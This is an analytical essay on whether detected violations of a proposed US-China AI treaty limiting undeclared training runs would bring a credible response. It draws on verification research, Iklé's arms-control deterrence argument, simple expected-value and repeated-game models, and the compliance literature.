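# Whether detected violations of an AI treaty would bring a credible response

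## What an AI treaty would forbid and what counts as a response

An AI treaty is a proposed agreement among states to limit, or at least monitor, the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The proposals draw on arms control treaties, which restrict nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they have the same main difficulty, which is that a state may sign and then cheat. Most research on this difficulty is about how to detect cheating, and much less is about how the other parties would respond. Yet a treaty deters cheating only if a government considering it expects to end up worse off. Response credibility is that government's estimate, before it cheats, of how likely it is to face a damaging response if caught.

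No treaty in force limits how large an AI system a country may train. There are no past violations or punishments to study, so every claim about what Washington or Beijing would do after a violation relies on reasoning about incentives and on precedent in other fields.

### Where the US-China talks stand

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each side alert the other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American export controls on advanced chips were not up for negotiation. Five days later, as Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (super intelligence is President Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation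 On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. They say the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up the channel. Neither passage contains a limit on training, a duty to declare anything or a penalty.

In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of September might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

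On November 10 Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times, in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent, as reported in The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control".

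The Shenzhen understanding is the closest the talks have come to a rule. It covers military use of AI but not its development, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor or enforce it, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on November 28. Another summit was due in Miami in December.

### A reference case

No AI treaty exists to examine, so this section uses a hypothetical one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China about training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. A run that used more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers would be illegal unless the state declared it in advance and let the other side monitor it. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters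 to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site when something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

This treaty forbids concealment but sets no caps, so either side may train as large a model as it likes if it does so openly. Daley describes this as a bargain to give warning, and thinks it plausible only if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from having to catch up in an emergency after a surprise would outweigh the gains from secrecy. If a large enough lead were decisive, the leader would have no reason to sign, and a leader that had already signed would have a strong reason to cheat.

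A state could break the agreement by running an undeclared job in a data center the secretariat knows about, or by building a secret one. It could also declare a run but lie about its size, or split a large run among several firms or countries so that each piece falls below the line. Refusing access might count too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could define non-cooperation as a violation in its own right.

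Proposals for an AI treaty differ on how much computation a training run could use before it is banned. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or their verification, four of which name thresholds. Their thresholds for an outright ban on a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold spread.

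### Why chips, and how anyone would notice

Controls usually apply to compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, because the other inputs are harder to control. Data and algorithms take up almost no physical space, and electricity has too many other uses. Inspectors can count chips, and very few firms can make the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A large training run also leaves traces while it is under way, since it needs thousands of chips working together and a great deal of power.

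Compute is only a proxy for the capabilities a treaty is meant to limit. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a training run below the threshold may eventually produce a model the threshold was meant to catch. Some newer models also become more capable by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Daley accepts both points but defends the threshold as a workable warning sign for the near term.

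Baker and colleagues sort the means of noticing a violation into six layers:

- Security features inside the chips could log what each chip has run.
- Taps on the network could intercept the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared job.
- Sensors could measure such things as power use, to check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing a site has done.
- Whistleblowers could report from inside a laboratory or data center.
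- Inspectors could interview staff and look for stories that do not match.
- Intelligence agencies could recruit sources, intercept communications and break into networks.

Satellite images would supplement all six. Inspectors could also check chips against a registry, which Scher and Thiergart consider more reliable than searching for secret buildings (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

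The one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on tested software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller sites, even though nobody was trying to hide them. About a million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips may have no traceable owner.

Some of the six layers are also closer to ready than others. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip and network methods until much more research is done, whereas whistleblowing, interviews and espionage need little new technology. One drawback they list for espionage is that third parties find it hard to verify. If an AI treaty were signed soon, its parties would therefore probably learn of cheating from the sources that governments are most reluctant to reveal.

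### Four steps from evidence to penalty

A case can fail at any of four steps: detection, acknowledgement, attribution and response. Detection means that a party or an inspectorate obtains evidence that a violation has probably occurred. Acknowledgement means that a government says so, either publicly or formally to the other party. Attribution is an official finding that names the violator. A response is any action taken because of the violation that changes what the violator gains or loses.

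Take an invented violation. The line stands at 10^25 FLOP. In a building that local records describe as a cold store, on the edge of a Chinese industrial park, 20,000 H100-class chips carry out an undeclared run of three times that size, which takes them about six weeks. (Swap the flags and put the building in Texas, and nothing below changes.)

An American satellite photographs the building, and its cooling towers look too large for it. But cold stores need cooling, and smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy, steady power. The analysts call the site suspicious and take no further action. This does not count as detection, because nobody has evidence that a violation has probably occurred.

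Suppose instead that a technician at the site talks to an American intelligence officer, and analysts become confident that China is violating the treaty. But a summit is two weeks away, and the technician may go to prison if the evidence comes out, so officials decide to wait and keep it classified. To Beijing, this looks the same as if the violation had never been detected.

Or Washington does raise the matter formally, and the secretariat gains access to the building. It finds the chips and some damaged logs. The cloud company that owns the site blames a customer in a third country, and Beijing says it knew nothing about either. Half the members of the secretariat's board answer to Washington and half to Beijing. The board certifies that an undeclared run took place but cannot agree on whom to attribute it to. Baker and colleagues suggest reporting duties as a partial remedy, because a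 host government can reasonably be expected to discover a violation on its own soil before foreigners do, so its silence would suggest complicity. This would help, but a government could still plead incompetence, sometimes truthfully.

Finally, suppose the board does name the Chinese state, and Washington expresses grave concern and asks for consultations. If nothing else happens, there has been no response, since China has lost nothing and still has the model. Suspending market access, imposing sanctions, launching a cyberattack on the site, or starting an undeclared American run in return would each be a response. A penalty counts only if it is imposed because of the violation. The chip restrictions of November 16 hurt China, but they would not qualify because no treaty violation prompted them. They also show a difficulty in the real relationship, where Washington already applies for competitive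 reasons some of the penalties it might want to hold in reserve.

Suppose, for illustration, that a would-be violator puts the chance of detection at 80%, of acknowledgement after detection at 60%, of attribution after acknowledgement at 70%, and of a damaging response after attribution at 50%. Response credibility is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%, and the overall chance that the violation brings a damaging response is about 17%. Better sensors that lift detection to 95% would increase that overall chance to 20%. Raising the chance of a response after attribution from 50% to 80% instead would increase it to 27%. Real cases are less orderly (a government might sabotage the site without accusing anyone, skipping acknowledgement and attribution), but the arithmetic suggests that improving detection soon stops being the most effective way to increase deterrence.

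### What the verification literature leaves out

Research has nevertheless focused on detection. Fred Iklé asked in 1961 what happens after detection, and the main technical studies of AI agreements set his question aside, usually explicitly. Scher and Thiergart examine how the United States and China could check on each other and state that "enforcement is out of scope". *How to Catch a GPU* uses "enforcement" in its subtitle to mean physical control, such as tracking chips from the factory or cutting the power to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten list among their limitations that they treat detection as the endpoint and do not specify what response would follow or what it would take to deter violations. They also leave what should trigger a response to future work.

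Baker and colleagues also exclude enforcement, reasonably citing the precedent of nuclear nonproliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies and states decide what to do about its findings, mostly through the UN Security Council. They do list some possible responses in a table. For serious violations, these range from reciprocal cheating through sanctions and export controls to cyber or military attack. Baker and colleagues note that such measures hurt both sides and would ideally never be used. For ambiguous evidence, the options are milder, ranging from requests for clarification to partial penalties. They do not estimate which response a government would choose against a rival the size of China or the United States, and the credibility of a response depends on that choice. Daley goes a little further, insisting that graduated consequences belong in the design from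 the start, but gives only two examples, enhanced inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access.

Designing verification is hard to separate from deciding how to punish violations. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, has a section titled "Enforcement shapes verification" and elsewhere gives an example involving hardware. If governments could not tolerate stolen chips that still work, data centers might need mechanisms to disable seized chips, and designers would have to plan for those when building the site. The type of enforcement also affects what evidence is needed. A treaty that relies on public sanctions needs inspectors and shared logs to produce proof it can show other countries, while an informant can be enough for one that relies on covert sabotage.

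## Iklé's argument that detection deters only through its consequences

Fred Iklé worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. When he wrote about treaty violations, officials in Washington were mostly worried about whether they could detect secret Soviet nuclear tests. *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) put the budget of Project Vela, the Defense Department's program on detection methods, at $60 million for one year, which made it the largest single American research investment in arms control.

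In a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it also feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He made the argument again in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, and applied it almost entirely to the proposed ban on nuclear tests. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes the central passage, where Iklé warns that a nation may cheat despite excellent inspection if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

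### The four consequences Iklé considered

If a country is caught exploding a nuclear bomb underground in breach of a test ban, the mildest consequence is condemnation. Iklé expected little from it, writing that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". Condemnation hurts a violator only if it leads to political or military changes, and he doubted that anyone would make them before the public moved on.

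The next consequence is the injured country's political reaction, such as economic sanctions or a diplomatic break. Iklé thought these would matter more to a cautious government than to an adventurous one. He also expected the injured country to lose interest in keeping them up. It would learn of the test only after it was over, and might see more promise in other dealings with the violator than in punishing something it could not undo. International organizations might strengthen its resolve, but the violator could also exploit their weaknesses. Iklé concluded that political and economic sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures behind them.

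Iklé divided the military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured country to the military position it would have held if the treaty had never existed. Under a test ban, that would mean catching up on the tests it had forgone. Iklé thought this prospect would do little to deter cheating, and he summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The violator gains an advantage if it goes undetected, and otherwise ends up where it would have been without the treaty.

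Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off than if it had kept the treaty. Iklé meant that the injured country should treat the violation as proof of hostile intent, stop relying on negotiated restraint and build up its forces until the violator's long-term position was worse than before. He did not mean an attack, since the two nuclear arsenals were already making that too dangerous. A government planning a secret test would have to weigh a short-term advantage against the risk of losing a longer competition.

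Iklé said that countries hoping to prevent violations must show their determination to make a "double sacrifice" by carrying a heavier defense burden and accepting the danger of a sharper arms race. Both sacrifices fall on the party that kept its word, which signed the treaty partly to avoid them. In 1961 Iklé expected many Americans to resist any military measure for fear of nuclear war, and he was pessimistic that a government could make a threat to respond convincing.

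### The expected gain from cheating

Iklé argued in prose, but his reasoning can also be written as a small calculation. Set the payoff for a state that keeps the treaty at zero. Let G be the gain from a violation that brings no response, and p the chance that the other side detects the violation. Let r be response credibility, the chance that a detected violation brings a damaging response, which already includes the chances of acknowledgement and attribution. If a response comes, the violator suffers a penalty C but still has the kept gain K, the part of the benefit that the response cannot take away.

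A violation can then end in three ways:

- Nobody detects it, with probability 1 − p, and the violator has G.
- Somebody detects it and no response follows, with probability p(1 − r), and the violator still has G.
- Somebody detects it and responds, with probability pr, and the violator has K − C.

The violator does equally well when nobody notices and when somebody notices but does nothing. Those two outcomes have a combined probability of 1 − pr, so cheating is worth, on average:

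(1 − pr)G + pr(K − C)

Cheating is worthwhile as long as this is above zero. If C is larger than K, it is worthwhile when pr is below G / (G + C − K). If the penalty C is no larger than the kept gain K, no amount of detection or resolve will deter cheating.

To take invented numbers, if the gain is 100, the penalty is 150, and a punished violator keeps none of the gain, the expression becomes 100 − 250pr. Cheating then has a positive expected value only if pr is below 0.4.

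| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of response once detected (r) | Kept gain (K) | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 32.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −12.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 60 | 14.5 |

If the chance of a response is only 0.3, a violator still gains 25 on average even when inspectors catch every violation. Raising that chance to 0.5 makes cheating a net loss on average, even if inspectors miss one violation in ten. But if the violator can keep 60 of its 100, the threshold for pr rises from 0.4 to about 0.53, and the same chances of detection and response no longer deter it.

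Because p and r multiply, raising the smaller of the two increases the product more. If p = 0.9 and r = 0.3, adding 0.1 to r raises the product by 0.09, while adding 0.1 to p raises it by only 0.03. Detection matters more than response when p is the smaller number. This might be true for a weak state hiding a small data center, which the great powers would be quite willing to punish but unlikely to catch. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator picks the route on which inspectors are least likely to catch it, so p for a treaty with five excellent safeguards and one poor one is roughly the detection rate of the poor one.

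In the invented case of the Chinese cold store, pr was about 0.17. With the same gain and penalty as here, cheating would be worth 58. Deterring it by severity alone would require raising the penalty from 150 to about 495, nearly five times the gain.

The double sacrifice makes such a large penalty less credible. The more a punishment hurts the country that imposes it, the less likely a violator is to believe it will be imposed, so r tends to fall as C rises. Suppose Washington replaces a penalty of 150 with one of 400, and Beijing, judging that the United States could hardly bear the harm to itself, lowers its estimate of r from 0.5 to 0.15. With p still at 0.9, the value of cheating rises from −12.5 to 32.5, so the harsher threat deters less.

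The formula also assumes that a government cares only about its average payoff. A cautious government would be deterred by a pr below the threshold, and a reckless one might cheat even above it. This fits Iklé's view that sanctions matter more to cautious violators.

### Why getting even does not deter

A purely restorative response leaves the violator no gain and no penalty, so K and C are both zero and the formula shrinks to (1 − pr)G. If G is 100, cheating is worth 50 when pr is 0.5 and 10 when pr is 0.9. Its value falls to zero only when detection and response are both certain, and it is never negative, so a government facing such a response has nothing to lose by trying.

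Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, reach a condition with the same implication by another route. They worked at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and were studying short-notice inspections for a future treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear arms. They rank four outcomes from the inspected country's point of view. Best is to cheat without a challenge, then to comply and have the inspector accept it, then to cheat and face a challenge. Worst is to comply and face a false accusation. Give the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. The country will comply only if

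x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1

where x is the chance that the inspector responds to a real violation, y the chance that it leaves a compliant country alone, V2 the value of a challenged violation and V3 the value of accepted compliance. If a challenged violation is worth as much as compliance, V2 equals V3 and the left side can never exceed 1, even with flawless inspection. Their ranking avoids this result by assuming that the country prefers a working treaty to a challenge.

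The result in Iklé's case depends on the same assumption. Setting C to zero means that the violator loses nothing when the treaty ends. If it valued the treaty at 150, losing it would be as bad as a penalty of 150, and a restorative response would deter once pr passed 0.4.

Some writers on AI assume that the treaty would have such value. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI pause in which the response to a secret advance is simply to restart development. This response can deter because Gan assumes that a joint pause lowers each country's risk of catastrophe and its development costs, and restarting would take these benefits away from both. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and presents a race to superintelligence as so dangerous to both sides that a treaty against it would be unlikely to need enforcement, provided that leaders understand the danger and act rationally.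 Iklé's cheater, by contrast, sees the treaty only as something that holds its rival back.

A fast exit from a treaty is not enough to deter violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, argues that if the injured side can abandon an agreement at once, the first to defect gains less from its head start. In the formula, a faster exit lowers K. But even if K is zero, a violator that loses nothing when the treaty ends still breaks even.

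### Whether better evidence brings a response

The formula oversimplifies by treating detection and response as separate. A government with photographs of forbidden missiles is more likely to act than one with an anonymous tip, so better inspection may raise r as well as p. Iklé partly recognized this when he wrote that evidence must strike the public as "authoritative and impartial", because democracies need public support to sustain a penalty.

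Lippitz and Strait combine the chances of detection and response in a single variable, x, which covers both the monitoring equipment and the inspector's policy on when to act. They do so because evidence that brings no response hardly matters to the violator. The inspector has to choose how much evidence to require before acting. If it acts on thin evidence, it misses few violations but accuses innocent countries, and if it waits for proof, many violations go unpunished.

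False accusations weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. In the earlier example, the gain was 100 and the penalty 150. If a country that keeps the treaty still has a one in five chance of suffering the penalty by mistake, compliance is worth −30 instead of zero. The chance of detection and response then has to exceed 0.52, up from 0.4, to make cheating worse than complying. A government that punishes on suspicion therefore deters less than its toughness would suggest.

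Inspections can also make a response less likely. Lippitz and Strait compare a country that relies on satellites and other intelligence with one that may also send inspectors to suspicious sites. Inspectors can turn a vague sighting into proof, which makes it easier to find the political will to act. They can also clear an innocent country. But once the right to inspect exists, a government may feel that it must use it before accusing anyone. The other side can refuse entry, move the missiles or hide them. An inspection that finds nothing then makes it hard to act on satellite evidence that might have been enough before. If inspections raise p from 0.5 to 0.6 but failed visits lower r from 0.9 to 0.6, the product drops from 0.45 to 0.36, and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

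However, inspections also make hiding more expensive. A country that expects visitors may have to scatter production over many small sites and pay extra for each weapon it conceals. If concealment costs 40 whether or not it succeeds, the threshold for pr falls from 0.4 to 0.24. With p at 0.9 and r at only 0.3, cheating would lose 7.5 instead of gaining 32.5. Verification can therefore deter without any greater readiness to punish, which qualifies Iklé's argument. For AI, Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long.

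Even so, good evidence does not guarantee a response. Roberts describes North Korea's breach of its nuclear commitments as beyond dispute, yet China ruled out sanctions and the United States settled for a negotiated freeze. He also suspects that some governments question American evidence because disputing it is more convenient than joining in a punishment. If so, better inspections would not overcome their reluctance to act.

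### Whether exposure is a penalty in itself

Exposure may also hurt a government even if nobody decides to punish it. Its leaders may look dishonest at home, or lose standing abroad that they care about. If the harm from exposure is E, the expected value of cheating falls by pE. With p at 0.9 and r at 0.3, E would have to exceed about 36, a little over a third of the gain, to deter cheating. If the violator expected no response, E would have to exceed 111, more than the whole gain.

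So exposure can tip a close decision, but it can rarely replace a response when a government stands to gain a lot by cheating. It also works only if somebody publicly acknowledges the violation. Exposure can even help some rulers. Roberts observes that for Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il, confrontation over their weapons was a way to gain legitimacy at home and brought some sympathy from governments that resented American power. Exposure probably matters most to cautious governments, which already have other reasons to comply.

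### What had changed by 2001

Roberts, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, returned to Iklé's question forty years later and counted nine changes since Iklé wrote. Several gave governments more ways to respond to violations. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of which had their own bodies for dealing with complaints. The UN Security Council had become the final authority on violations of the main treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments had also learned more about when sanctions work and how to aim them at particular companies. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions played a major part in moving its leaders toward a deal.

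Other changes made a response harder. What a nuclear test ban prohibits is fairly clear, but biological research for defense is legal and can look much like research for attack, so governments had more to argue about. Treaties also had many members, most of whom are not threatened by any given violation. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's program, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Pressure groups, companies and the media had also joined the debate. Some supporters of arms control avoided talking about violations for fear of discrediting the treaties, while some opponents cited every allegation as proof that treaties were useless.

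The United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally in 1969 and was not going to rebuild them in response to Russian cheating, so the restorative response Iklé had in mind was no longer available for that treaty. It looked instead to defenses against such weapons and, with weaker states, to the possibility of striking first.

Roberts judged that the problem had hardly changed, although the context had changed fundamentally. Some states still signed treaties intending to cheat, and he found few examples of a violator returning to compliance without a change of regime. The Security Council disappointed him most. Its members agreed in the early 1990s that Iraq must give up its unconventional weapons, and they backed inspectors for several years. Then some permanent members grew eager to resume the oil trade, and some came to believe that the United States would keep the sanctions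 until Saddam Hussein fell, whatever the inspectors reported. A violator has less reason to comply if it expects the penalty to continue anyway. Washington also found little or no support for economic penalties on India and Pakistan when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, though the tests broke no treaty either had signed.

These cases show that detection can fail to bring an effective response, but not how often. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research organization, examined Iklé's question through four cases: German violations of the Versailles treaty, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. It chose cases in which the violation was not in dispute, which makes them useful for studying how governments respond but leaves out every government that considered cheating and decided against it.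 Roberts also wrote too early to see how his two main cases turned out. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

His most hopeful observation was that the worst violators were now isolated "rogue" states, against which the major powers could act together. That would not help with an AI treaty between the United States and China. Each would be watching a rival of comparable strength with a Security Council veto, which is closer to the situation Iklé faced in 1961. Unlike the United States with biological weapons, both countries would still have the chips and laboratories to resume what they had given up. A restorative response would probably be easier to threaten than a punitive one, and how well it deterred would depend on what the violator thought it would lose when the treaty ended.

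## Whether states keep treaties without fear of punishment

Iklé assumed that a government decides whether to cheat by weighing the gain against the likely penalty. Many international lawyers think governments seldom treat their commitments this way. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that most breaches are problems to manage. Their critics, who belong to the enforcement school, named this position the managerial school and hold that serious limits need a credible threat behind them.

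### The case for managing breaches

The legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes share his outlook but say no one could prove it. Nobody knows, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They think the opposite claim, that states keep their word only when it suits them, is just as untestable. So they take as a working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and give reasons why this is plausible.

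Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule unless something has clearly changed. Anyone who proposes breaking it has to win over colleagues. Governments also sign only treaties whose terms they accept, often after years of bargaining among their own agencies and with other states, so the text already reflects much of what they want. Chayes and Chayes add that governments, like people, generally feel obliged to obey the law.

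Breaches often happen because a treaty's wording is ambiguous. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms banned deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites, yet the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while it modified them. In other cases a government lacks the capacity to comply. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of them. Most of the rest were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. A government can also fall behind schedule without deciding to cheat, because big changes take time.

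Sanctions would not fix these problems. Chayes and Chayes consider them costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect, which they say is why governments rarely use them. Chayes and Chayes prefer clarifying the rules, helping governments that are struggling, and repeatedly asking a suspected violator to explain itself until it must either comply or openly defy the treaty. They also think a treaty can survive a fair amount of cheating, much as a speed limit survives drivers who exceed it by ten miles an hour.

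They expect governments to be stricter where national security is at stake, which brings their argument closer to Iklé's. They write that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defense system in breach of the 1972 treaty against such systems, the United States would have reacted with hostility "across the board", and cooperation would have suffered for a long time. A Soviet leader who foresaw that reaction would have had a selfish reason to comply, even though the treaty set no penalty.

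### The reply that easy treaties get good compliance

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually good and enforcement rare, but they explain both facts differently. They argue that governments choose which treaties to negotiate, and seldom spend years on one that they expect the parties to break. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals did any harm. She finds no more wrong notes at concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that lost rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

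On this view, the important factor is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Much Cold War arms control was shallow. The 1972 interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and the 1979 treaty allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. START, signed in 1991, went much further and cut warheads by about 40 percent. But the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say how many warheads it would have kept without the treaty.

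The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it often. One Japanese cruiser and one Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, which is hard to attribute to vague wording. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, according to a history that Downs and colleagues cite, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about.

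Members of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, used its sanctions only once, partly because an accused government could veto them. In the 1990s they lowered trade barriers much further and founded the World Trade Organization, where retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper cuts without the stronger enforcement.

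Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where nobody could easily check, and captains routinely ignored it. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port, and compliance rose to nearly 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes attribute the rise to a better rule. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right, since a visible violation is easier to punish. However, the ports were dealing with shipping companies, and they have no similar leverage over a great power.

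The two schools also differ over what transparency does. Chayes and Chayes have argued that a high chance of discovery deters a would-be violator "regardless of the prospect of sanctions", because it reduces the expected benefit. Downs and colleagues side with Iklé on this question. Discovery reduces the benefit if the benefit depends on secrecy, as it does for a surprise attack, but a trained AI model still works after a rival has found out about it.

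Their argument shows that good compliance with easy treaties is weak evidence about hard ones, but they concede that it does not prove hard ones need enforcement. Few treaties are both hard and strongly enforced, so there are few direct tests of this.

### How a treaty can enforce itself

A treaty may also hold because each side wants the other to keep complying. Game theorists study this with a repeated game, in which two governments choose again and again whether to hold back. In each round a government receives R if both hold back and P if neither does. If it cheats while the other holds back, it receives T, which is the largest of the three. (These capitals have nothing to do with the p and r of Iklé's one-off calculation.)

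Let w be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. A patient government has a high w, and a government that doubts there will be a next round has a low one. Suppose that each side complies until the other cheats and then never complies again. A government that keeps the treaty receives R in every round, which adds up to

R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w)

A government that cheats receives T once and P from then on:

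T + wP / (1 − w)

Keeping the treaty is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − w gives R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, which rearranges to

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator, T − R, is what a government gains immediately by cheating, and a larger gap between R and P makes the condition easier to meet. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the government must give the next round at least half the weight of this one. If T is 20 instead, the required weight rises to 17/19, or about 0.89.

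The only penalty here is Iklé's restorative response, the end of the treaty, and it deters because both sides value the treaty.

The calculation also assumes that the other side always notices a breach and always reacts. If a breach ends the deal only with probability q, the condition becomes

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + q(R − P))

In the invented case of the Chinese cold store, the overall chance of a response was about 0.17. Using that figure for q gives:

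| Payoff from cheating (T) | Chance that a breach ends the deal (q) | Weight needed on the next round (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

So a self-enforcing treaty still depends on detection and on a willingness to act.

A threat never to cooperate again is also hard to believe, since both sides would gain by making a new deal. If the breakdown is temporary, w is 0.95 and the other side always reacts, two rounds of mutual non-restraint are enough to deter cheating when T is 5, but it takes twelve when T is 20. Downs and colleagues find the same pattern, with the same weight of 0.95, in a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. A 5 percent cut needs the threat of two rounds of punishment. Even the threat of a permanent breakdown cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to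 cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen.

### What a decisive lead would change

So far, a state that cheated has kept its advantage for one round and then returned to ordinary rivalry. Some people expect advanced AI to be different because the first country to reach a certain level could keep its lead whatever the others did. In that case, the violator would lose little if the treaty ended.

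Suppose cheating yields 5 in the first round and a chance d of a permanent lead worth 20 in every later round. Without that lead, the violator gets 1 per round. Its expected payoff after the breach is then 1 + 19d per round, which exceeds the 3 it would get by complying once d passes 2/19, or about 11 percent. Above that threshold, cheating is the better choice however much a government values the future. Patience makes cheating more attractive, because a government that cares about the distant future has more reason to want a permanent lead.

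The same belief can give a government more reason to preserve the treaty if it expects to lose an open race. If P falls from 1 to −10 because the government would probably lose the race, and a secret breach still yields 20 for only one round, the weight needed drops from 0.89 to about 0.57. Belief in a decisive lead is therefore most dangerous in a government that expects to win. But a government that is behind may also be tempted to cheat if it decides that a secret head start is its only chance of winning.

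Cooperation is also harder to sustain when both sides know when the contest will end. In the last round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both sides cheat. Each foresees this and has no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Governments will never know the end date exactly, but one that expects a decisive AI system within two years has little future cooperation to lose by cheating. Nobody knows whether an AI lead would be decisive, but deterrence weakens if even one government thinks it might be.

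### Reputation as a further cost

A state that breaks one treaty may find it harder to make others. Some scholars think a broken promise lowers trust in a state generally, some think a state has a separate reputation in each field, and others doubt that reputation matters much.

The best evidence comes from states that left treaties openly. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) used United Nations records to compare how often other countries ratified agreements with a state before and after it withdrew from a multilateral treaty. Across 222 withdrawals, Schmidt found that the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years. Countries outside the treaty did not react similarly. The damage was greater when the exit drew more public attention, and it extended to agreements on other subjects only when the state had left a security or economic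 treaty.

Most of these exits were lawful, and a secret violation might cause more anger. But a state can deny a secret violation, which it can't do with a public withdrawal. The count also gives a minor technical convention the same weight as a major alliance. Still, the findings suggest that a breach does some harm to a state's relations in other fields, mainly with the partners the breach affected.

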